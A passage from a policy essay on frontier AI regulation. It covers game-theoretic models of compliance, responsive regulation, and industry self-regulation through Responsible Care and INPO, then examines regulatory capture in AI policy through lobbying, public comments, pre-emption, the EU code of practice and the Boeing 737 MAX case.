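| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 |

Scholz's typical corporation, with a d of 0.8, would therefore comply only if the regulator detected at least a quarter of its evasions. If the regulator detected only one in ten, the corporation would cheat, even though the penalty lasts forever.

A race between companies makes cooperation harder to sustain by lowering d. Suppose the same corporation comes to believe that its dealings with the regulator have a 30 percent chance of ending each round, perhaps because a rival will have won the market. Its d falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the regulator has to detect about 79 percent of evasions to sustain cooperation. Below a d of 0.5, even perfect detection isn't enough. An AI company whose executives believe that the next two years will settle everything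 is in roughly this position. Companies that are losing the race may pose the greatest risk. Scholz cited his own unpublished work with Syng Rhee, which found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law.

A heavier penalty can make up for poor detection. If strict treatment lowered the company's payoff by 20 a round instead of 2, a detection rate of one in ten would deter it as well as perfect detection did before. But the company has to believe that the regulator would impose such a penalty, and regulators often hesitate to.

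### Where the simple game goes wrong

The regulator in this game never accuses an innocent company. Suppose instead that in each round it has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a compliant company has cheated. With a detection rate of 0.25, the lowest d at which compliance pays rises from 0.8 to about 0.87, because a company that complies can still be treated as a cheat. After 20 rounds, only about 36 percent of companies that had always complied would still be on good terms with the regulator. False alarms seem likely in AI safety, where a bad test result may come from carelessness, a badly designed test or bad luck.

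Permanent strictness simplifies the algebra but is a poor policy because, as Scholz objected, a firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. A fixed term can work instead. With a d of 0.9 and a detection rate of 0.25, six rounds of strictness are enough to deter evasion. One round would never be enough with these payoffs, so a regulator can also be too forgiving.

The game also has a single, permanent regulator, whereas governments change. Scholz showed that if a company expects a change that will make cooperation unrewarding, it will stop cooperating some time before the change arrives. The American testing body has had three names and at least two missions since 2023. A company would be rash to assume that today's officials will still be there in five years to reward its cooperation or punish its deception.

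Cooperation is harder to sustain with several companies, because the reward for complying depends on what rivals do. Suppose a rival's undetected cheating cuts a compliant company's earnings from 3 to 2 and changes nothing else. If its own cheating would always be detected, the compliant company needs a d of at least 0.75, up from 0.5. Companies also differ in how much they care about the future. If the agency sets a single standard to suit the least willing company, it loses the extra effort the others would have made. If it sets a stricter one, the least willing company will evade it.

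### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) adopted tit for tat but dropped the assumption that companies care only about money. Braithwaite, a criminologist, had interviewed executives and watched inspections in the pharmaceutical, coal and nursing-home industries. He saw nursing-home managers make costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Some told him they did so because it was the law, others because the inspector was right about what the residents needed. He also heard plenty of talk about responsibility that led to no action. He concluded that the same executive may be a profit-maximiser in one situation and a conscientious citizen in another.

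A regulator therefore can't rely on persuasion alone, because companies will exploit it when money is their main concern. But if the regulator relies on punishment, people who were trying to do the right thing resent being treated as cheats and stop volunteering effort. Industries under constant punishment also learn to resist together, sharing legal tactics and looking for loopholes, which the government then closes with ever more detailed rules. A regulator that starts with persuasion loses little if the company is willing to cooperate, and soon finds out if it isn't.

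Ayres and Braithwaite arranged the regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. It starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end, and rises through warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties to the loss of the company's licence, which they called "corporate capital punishment". They called a regulator with such powers a "benign big gun", because the threat of severe penalties lets it treat most cases gently. The intermediate penalties matter because a regulator that can only close the company won't do so over a late report, and the company knows that. *Brief book review responsive regulation* (2020) stresses that soft methods work only while the regulator is able and willing to use the severe ones.

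The book's second pyramid covers types of regulation, from self-regulation up to detailed government rules. One of the middle steps is enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own safety rules, a public body approves them, and the government enforces them if the company fails to. This would suit frontier developers fairly well. The leading ones already write their own safety policies, so the government would only have to add approval and enforcement.

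Officials who can move up and down the pyramid as they choose could also abuse that power. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted legal limits on penalties and a right of appeal to independent courts.

CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, so it has only the base of this pyramid. It can test a model and advise its developer, but it cannot itself penalize a developer that ignores the advice. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite considers a similar problem in poor countries, whose governments struggle to escalate against powerful corporations. He proposes "networked escalation", in which a weak regulator brings in more and more allies. A small AI agency might do the same with foreign regulators, large customers and the courts, although allies who can decline to help are a less certain threat than a penalty written into law.

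### Conditions that favour cooperation also favour capture

Cooperation grows when the same people deal with each other often, and so does the risk of regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy against the public interest. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. It found that agencies were more likely to prefer cooperation to prosecution under four conditions:

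- They oversaw few companies.
- They dealt with a single industry.
- They sent the same inspectors to the same companies.
- They recruited many inspectors from the industry.

The first two fit frontier AI almost perfectly, since Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The other two are likely wherever an agency is small and most experts work for the companies.

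Each condition that helps cooperation can also help capture or corruption. An inspector who knows a company well can tell an honest mistake from a dishonest one, but may also come to see everything from the company's side, or hope for a job there. Bribery is also safer between people who have had time to sound each other out, and more profitable if they can repeat it. In the Australian study, corruption seemed more likely in agencies that combined close relationships with regular penalties, since officials who can impose penalties can take bribes to waive them. Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that the data behind this finding were "highly speculative".

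In Scholz's factory example, the agency would be captured if the industry's political support were worth as much to it as 26 tons of pollution. The agency would then do better by being flexible whatever the company did, so the company would evade in every round. Scholz also thought companies might band together and offer a lower standard of compliance, which the agency would accept if its only alternative was to fight them all. He expected this mostly where an isolated agency faced one well-organised industry. American frontier developers, with their shared forum and accord, are at least partly organised in this way.

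The usual defences against capture weaken cooperation. If agencies rotate inspectors, no inspector gets to know a company. If legislators replace officials' discretion with detailed rules, officials can no longer accept a cheaper or better solution of the kind the agency accepted in the first California case. Reiss (2012) argues that whether a close relationship serves or undermines the public interest is an empirical question, and that finding out which to expect is more useful than calling regulators captured. She also points out that companies' help can be valuable because it lets regulators avoid unintended consequences.

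### Tripartism and its difficulties

Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy was to keep the relationship close and add a third party. Under tripartism, a public-interest group gets the same information as the regulator, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right to sue or prosecute. A company that has won over the regulator still has to worry about the group, and the regulator has to worry that the group will expose any violation it lets pass.

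The group can have a stake in the outcome. Elected union representatives can defend workers' safety, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought that car-rental firms might be the best guardians of a law on car quality, because they buy so many cars. By the same reasoning, companies whose systems AI agents have broken into would be good at monitoring how developers contain their agents. They know the harm a failure causes and can understand the technical evidence.

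In the simplest version, either the government or a council of public-interest groups selects the group. A government that wanted to avoid conflict could choose a compliant one. A council would avoid that problem, but AI campaigners disagree about which harms matter most, so the choice of group would partly decide which harms the regulator focused on.

The group can also be captured, as Ayres and Braithwaite conceded. Adding a second guardian to watch the first would only shift the problem to the second, so they proposed making the position contestable, with rival groups, and rival candidates within each group, ready to replace a representative who became too friendly with the company. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* finds this too optimistic about how subtly interest groups exert influence. In AI safety, companies can exert such influence through access to their models, which many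 of the groups with the relevant expertise depend on. A watchdog with a legal right to information would depend on companies less than METR does today.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than for most industries. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of the group to have access to everything the regulator knows. For a frontier model, that could include working instructions for a cyberattack, or technical details that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. Limiting access to a few vetted representatives would protect the secrets, but ordinary members could no longer judge whether those representatives were doing their job, as contestability requires.

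As a compromise, only vetted representatives could see the hazardous technical evidence, while the public would learn what the regulator asked for, what it received and which violations it excused. This would preserve most of the protection against capture, as long as the company did not decide what counted as hazardous.

*Empowering Stakeholders* gives other grounds for scepticism. It concludes that such collaboration needs, at a minimum, local issues, groups that are willing to cooperate and a way of keeping fringe groups out. Frontier AI is not a local issue, and deciding which groups to keep out would be highly contentious. Some critics want to halt frontier development altogether and others think the catastrophic risks are imaginary, so excluding either side as fringe would prejudge the dispute.

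Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. For AI, its safest element is probably the public interest group's right to sue, because a court can protect secrets and the group can sue without anyone's invitation.

### Responsible Care: self-regulation without penalties

Researchers have used the chemical industry to study what happens when companies make joint promises and nobody punishes those who break them. The American industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990.

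Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none for that reason when King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme had worked.

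King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility would normally emit, given its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far each one was above or below that level. The number of participating companies in the sample grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

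Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, even compared with others in the same branch. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant when King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but not when they used a method that relied on companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them improve faster than non-members.

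Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, and improvement sped up after 1990. But the programme's members improved no faster than they had before it began, so the speed-up came from non-members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn public attention to them.

The study's models explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly. The study also measured only toxic emissions, while the codes covered worker safety and emergency planning as well. Still, the pattern fits the theory. A badly performing company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little, since outsiders found it hard to tell one member from another. In the terms of the worked example, detection was poor and the penalty close to zero. *Policing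 Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), an Australian study, had already pointed to collective-action problems in Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explained that such problems are common because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

The programme later changed. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme verified by third parties. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had directly helped the programme improve. He concluded that effective programmes check compliance impartially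 and discipline members through pressure from nongovernmental organisations or the threat of government regulation.

The White House Accord has more outside checking than the original Responsible Care, because each signatory must hire an external auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so the public may still be unable to tell a careful signatory from a careless one. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law required factories to publish their emissions. Their study would be very hard to repeat on AI companies, which publish no comparable figures.

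### INPO: self-regulation with a regulator behind it

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It is a private body, like the chemical association, and assesses its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, according to King and Lenox, who compared it with Responsible Care.

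INPO had the backing of a regulator that could impose severe penalties, which the chemical association lacked. That regulator was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time of King and Lenox's study, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member. The commission could then make its own inspection, and in one of the two cases it ordered a shutdown. This arrangement resembles the enforcement pyramid. Colleagues in the industry applied the pressure at the base, and a public body held the severe penalty at the top and rarely had to use it.

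Comparing two industries can't prove that the regulator caused INPO's better result. INPO also had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation reduced competition among them, so an operator that spent more on safety had less reason to fear losing customers. Either difference could also explain the result. King and Lenox only hypothesized that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and have no stake in the outcome.

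Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, but they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did, which makes cheating more tempting and future cooperation less valuable. If Clayton does let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, that organisation could copy INPO's inspections and peer pressure fairly quickly. It would still need to be able to report a stubborn member to a public body with the power to stop that member's work.

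## Regulatory capture: definition, channels and evidence

Critics of close cooperation between governments and AI companies often say that the companies have captured their regulators, but this is hard to check. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) questions the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation, since accusing others of capture can serve a company's own interests. A usable definition of capture has to allow for the possibility that an accusation is false.

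### Two conditions

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as occurring when a policy outcome both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers.

| | Industry influence caused the outcome | The outcome had other causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Against the public interest** | Capture | Ordinary policy failure, such as a legal threshold that goes out of date |
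| **In the public interest** | Useful industry advice | Good policy made without the industry's help, or despite its opposition |

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his thesis that "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule can be worth a great deal to each of a few companies while costing each voter very little, so only the companies organise. In Stigler's model, established companies use this advantage to obtain strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep new competitors out.

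According to Wei and colleagues, most people who talk about capture in AI policy have Stigler's account in mind. Under that account, a company that asks for licensing is the natural suspect. Wei and colleagues' own definition also covers companies that get rules weakened or dropped, so a company that defeats a licensing bill can be a suspect too.

Several things that look like capture can also happen under honest government. Lobbying often fails to influence policy. Companies also give useful expert advice, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. Officials may agree with a company because they reached the same view from the same evidence. As *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies capture, has argued that a rule can match one group's preferences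 without this establishing capture.

Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what officials would probably have done without the pressure. Earlier drafts, meeting records and the reasons officials gave at the time can help. The case for capture is fairly good if an agency drops a requirement soon after a company complains and never cites new evidence, but weak if the company showed that the requirement was technically impossible.

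### Disagreement about the public interest

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The others included innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment, which can easily conflict. The defeat of a strict safety bill may look like a success to someone who puts innovation first and like capture to someone worried about catastrophe. Wei and colleagues did not try to settle which outcomes should count.

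One approach is to apply the term "regulatory capture" only to outcomes that almost everyone rejects, such as the catastrophic accidents, financial downturns and monopolies cited in the research literature. This keeps accusations of capture fair, but for accidents it can identify capture only after people have been hurt.

Another approach is to judge an agency by the mission it was given, but this works badly when the mission has changed. CAISI's job is now to be industry's main contact in government, so by that standard a close relationship with the companies is a success. But critics are asking whether the change of mission was itself in the public interest.

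Dickinson looks at how a decision was made, using the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 as his main example. Legislators hurriedly passed it to head off a privacy ballot initiative, funded by a wealthy property developer, that they feared voters would approve. They relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. Dickinson says that this softened the requirements, and that large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones.

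He complains that the legislature circumvented voters' preferences, but he doesn't claim that those preferences would have made good policy. He also accepts that the law expanded users' rights and that legislators had good reason to seek advice. The public probably gained compared with having no law at all but may have lost compared with the initiative, so an accusation of capture means little unless the accuser says which comparison they are making.

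A narrower question is whether industry pressure removed a protection that the responsible officials had judged necessary, without giving them new evidence. This avoids much of the dispute because people can be concerned about such a case without first deciding how much innovation is worth, although the officials may have been wrong about the protection. The question misses earlier influence on what officials think is necessary.

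### How influence reaches policymakers

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, people at American think tanks and advocacy groups, and four European interviewees, one of them British. None was working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

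| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research through money, computing power or careers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Deference to industry's technical or social standing |
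| Media capture | 7 | Influencing coverage through sponsorship or relationships |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, hospitality or prestige |

These numbers count the interviews in which each channel came up as important. They don't measure how much any channel changed policy, and they may understate the influence of less visible channels.

**Agenda-setting.** According to the interviewees, companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to beat China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety oversight to win the race. He thinks this belief is wrong and that security calls for stronger regulation. But he also says that many policymakers have embraced it, and some may have reached it without help from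 companies. Agenda-setting is hardest to distinguish from honest agreement when officials sincerely hold the view that suits the industry.

Companies can also set the agenda by regulating themselves before lawmakers act. Experts told Wei and colleagues that company safety policies and the 2023 White House commitments had shaped what lawmakers thought regulation should look like. Wei and colleagues added that this isn't always harmful, since self-regulation is often beneficial. A former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which companies move an argument into the "technical weeds", where they know far more than anyone else. The staffer compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Technical detail can improve a rule, but it can also exclude groups that have a legitimate stake in a political decision and lack the machine-learning staff to take part.

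**Advocacy.** Much of the lobbying happened at private meetings and dinners. One interviewee said that elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Trade associations can present a position decided by a few large members as the consensus of a whole industry. Many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

**Information management.** Because companies know more than their overseers, they can choose what the overseers learn. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies said nothing about their training data. Companies also selected attractive examples of responsible use, which can make a rule seem unnecessary without anyone lying.

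**The revolving door** is the movement of staff between government and industry. Interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, a top aide to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. These cases show that a company can gain knowledge of the policy process and a warmer reception by hiring a public official, but neither establishes that an official did a favour in the hope of a job.

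Companies also helped fund technical staff in Congress. The former staffer thought the extra expertise made offices less likely to support the most extreme kinds of regulation. This could be because the experts served their funders or because they spotted bad ideas, an uncertainty that offices avoid when they pay their own experts.

**Status.** Some company executives dismissed outside experts as old and out of date, and promoted the view that only people who build AI understand its risks. An interviewee at a European think tank thought politicians liked being close to "the cool tech CEO". Developers often do know more, as the case for partnership assumes, but it is a mistake to treat knowing how to build a model as knowing how much risk the public should accept.

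**Academic research.** Industry money can shape research without corrupting any researcher. A company can fund academics who already agree with it, and their views become more prominent because they have more money, students and invitations. Researchers who borrow a company's computing power have reason to choose questions that the company finds useful. One AI ethics researcher recalled asking a small group of corporate critics at an academic conference how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and finding that a large percentage had. Their example shows that researchers with industry ties can still criticize companies, but also how few researchers have no such ties.

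### What experts feared in 2024

Most of the interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and duties that fell on the businesses using a model instead of the developer that built it. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One, a think-tank executive, said that developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet a commercial success. Another, an economist, thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

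Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence the companies had. With regulation still under debate, Wei and colleagues warned against saying that capture had happened.

Two findings from the interviews are now noticeably dated. Developers have since found plenty of paying customers, so the executive's reason for dismissing regulatory barriers no longer holds. And no interviewee thought that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulation, meaning who regulates and with what powers. By late 2026, the White House Accord had been signed, an industry self-regulatory organisation was under discussion, and that structure was one of the main things at stake.

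*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, 2026) goes further, treating capture as already extensive and describing government as complicit in it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane and her co-authors found former policymakers working for or advising major AI companies, large donations to political parties, and public officials who owned equity in companies under regulation. An official who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest even if the company never contacts them. These are all routes to influence, but establishing capture requires linking them to a particular decision that harmed the public.

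### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of one kind of regulatory capture in the written comments that anyone can submit when a US federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. In theory, companies could use these comments to swamp officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to answer, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture".

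The researchers collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. They used language models to extract and sort the sources that each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

Businesses were the largest group, but they cited less than every other group except individuals. For comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

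Companies cited little evidence, which doesn't fit the theory that they overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also thought that citing so little evidence was inconsistent with companies' own calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

Commenters of all kinds cited their own work, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities cited their own research most often, but most of those citations were to peer-reviewed work. About 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed. That figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further work.

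Citations are an imperfect measure of information. The study categorizes a technical report on a developer's own website as a website, as it does a news story, so it may understate how much technical material companies supplied. The business category also covers many firms that don't build frontier models. Most importantly, Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of the evidence changed an official's mind, because many of the proposals had not yet led to a rule.

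Other research on rulemaking suggests that comments matter, but less than the volume of replies implies. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. A company with a weak written comment may lobby more effectively in meetings, which leave far fewer records for researchers to count.

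### Lobbying and election spending

In 2023, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent, and industry organisations hired 85 percent of them, according to figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen cited by Wei and colleagues. In Brussels, industry accounted for 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year. These figures measure access, and some imbalance in access is to be expected if companies know things that officials need to know. But it is hard to see why officials should need more than three meetings with industry for every one with everyone else.

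The industry then began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million in commitments. The network centres on a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light, nationally uniform AI rules, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on frontier AI safety. Meta set up its own political groups for state races. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

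Leading the Future and Public First Action support opposing policies, so the industry's donations did not all support the same outcome. Both donations still deserve the same scrutiny. Anthropic may sincerely want stronger rules and may also benefit if those rules resemble what it already does. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz may sincerely believe that state laws would slow a valuable technology, and their investments would gain from weaker laws.

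Election spending can affect policy without getting anyone elected. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that when Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund like-minded candidates, many elected officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Deterrence by donors is therefore a plausible route to capture, but it is especially hard to prove because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of such a campaign leaves no vote to examine.

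### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means a federal law overrides state law. Companies reasonably argue that without it, a developer releasing one model nationwide may have to satisfy dozens of different statutes, which would be hardest for small companies. The dispute is mainly about what would replace the state laws.

In May 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) reports that the proposal failed after Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. She objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own protections. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

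In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Administration officials also urged Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Around the same time, the administration was considering government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked.

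The failed ban wasn't capture, because it produced no policy. The pressure on the two states comes closer, since legislators there had concluded that their constituents needed some protection. But the pressure came from federal officials, who had their own reasons, including rivalry with China and a general dislike of regulation. To call it capture, a critic would have to show that the officials wouldn't have acted without the companies' lobbying. If Congress ever replaces state laws with comparable federal duties, the accusation will be weak even if every company lobbied for the change, but it will be much stronger if Congress overrides those laws without replacing them.

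### The EU code of practice

The European Union gave companies a formal role in writing the details of their obligations. Its AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society. Campaign groups complained that model developers got special workshops with the drafters, while other participants had less access.

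OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal is some evidence that the industry didn't simply write its own rules, but a code can be too weak to protect the public and still too strict for one company. Better evidence would come from comparing successive drafts and recording which duties disappeared, who had objected to them and what reasons the drafters gave. The process left enough documents for someone to attempt this.

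The Act had faced similar pressure. A European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. There could be sound technical reasons for either change, but both would have reduced the number of models covered by the strictest rules.

### When a company supports a bill that binds it

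In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, which imposed transparency duties on Anthropic and other large developers. Supporters of the company could call this public spirit. A sceptic could cite the former congressional staffer who told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs hardly change while its competitors have to catch up.

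Both explanations can be true, and the definition of capture doesn't require choosing between them. If the duties protect the public and competitors can reasonably meet them, the outcome is good and there has been no capture, whatever the company's motive. The endorsement would be suspicious if the bill required a particular method that only its supporter used, when other methods were equally safe. Motive still helps predict what the company will do next, since a company that supports a bill because compliance costs it little may oppose the next one.

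### When a company opposes a bill that experts also dispute

California's earlier Senate Bill 1047 is a harder case. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, large parts of the technology industry fought the bill despite having publicly supported oversight. The institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, considers the bill a narrow measure. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

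But independent experts also disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI scientist, argued that it would harm academic research and open-source development. Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism of its computing threshold was also serious. The governor could have vetoed the bill over any of these objections without having been captured.

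The industry's inconsistency shows that a company's general support for regulation is a poor guide to how it will treat a specific bill. It is much weaker evidence about the governor, who would have heard some of the same objections even if no company had lobbied him.

### When companies use safety to resist regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technical measures companies present as solutions to public concerns, including encryption, model evaluations and alignment techniques, also serve as "mechanisms of legal influence". In Tran and colleagues' summary, part of the argument is that technical statements about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

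This argument is easy to take too far. A seat belt saves lives even if the carmaker installed it voluntarily in the hope of avoiding a law. Likewise, a company's safety evaluations may be both good science and useful for lobbying. Treating all such work as manipulation would give companies a reason to do less of it.

When a company offers a safety technique as a substitute for a legal duty, legislators should ask whether outsiders can check that the technique works, and whether the duty would catch failures that the technique would miss. Outsiders cannot verify an evaluation that a company designs, runs and publishes at its own discretion, and it would miss failures that a legal duty would catch, however good the researchers are. Legislators who drop a reporting duty because of such an evaluation give up an enforceable protection for one they cannot enforce.

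### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long delegated much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who are paid by their company but act on the regulator's behalf. The reasons for this arrangement are much the same as those for partnering with AI companies.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

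The House transportation committee found in its September 2020 report that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure.

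The outcome was plainly against the public interest, so whether this was capture depends on the cause. Deception was part of the cause. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. An agency that decides wrongly because a company lied to it is a victim of information asymmetry, and calling it captured blames the agency for the company's deception. But when managers overrule their own engineers because a manufacturer objects, the agency knows about the problem and gives way, which fits the definition of capture well.

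Boeing also lobbied for a law that expanded delegation. Congress passed it in October 2018, more than a year after the aircraft's certification, so the law can't have caused the certification, though critics often cite it as evidence of capture. The law may itself be an example of capture, but a critic still needs to connect the influence to the specific decision.

The most useful lesson for AI is that people who inspect a company from the inside need a safe way to report to someone outside it, and an employer who can't punish them for doing so. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had expertise and inside access, two of the main benefits that supporters of partnership hope for, but Boeing controlled their careers. The committee found that some of them knew about the simulator test and did not tell the FAA.

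### Do AI companies want barriers to entry?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, disputes the best-known fear of capture, saying that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition". He accepts that regulated companies often shape rules in their own interest, and that this needn't involve corruption. It can result from ordinary contact between companies and a regulator that knows less than they do.

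The historical claim is plausible and consistent with the interviews from 2024, but it comes with little evidence. Ball's supporting note cites Lina Khan's work on Amazon to argue that large technology companies have exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. Dickinson offers evidence against it. Besides the California privacy law, he cites a March 2025 letter to the White House in which, he says, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek "state-controlled" and recommended that the government ban its models. There may be good security reasons for such a ban, but it would also remove one of OpenAI's competitors.

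Even if Ball is entirely right, he answers only Stigler's version of capture. A company that has never sought a barrier to entry may still have weakened a safety rule, which is what most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried about.

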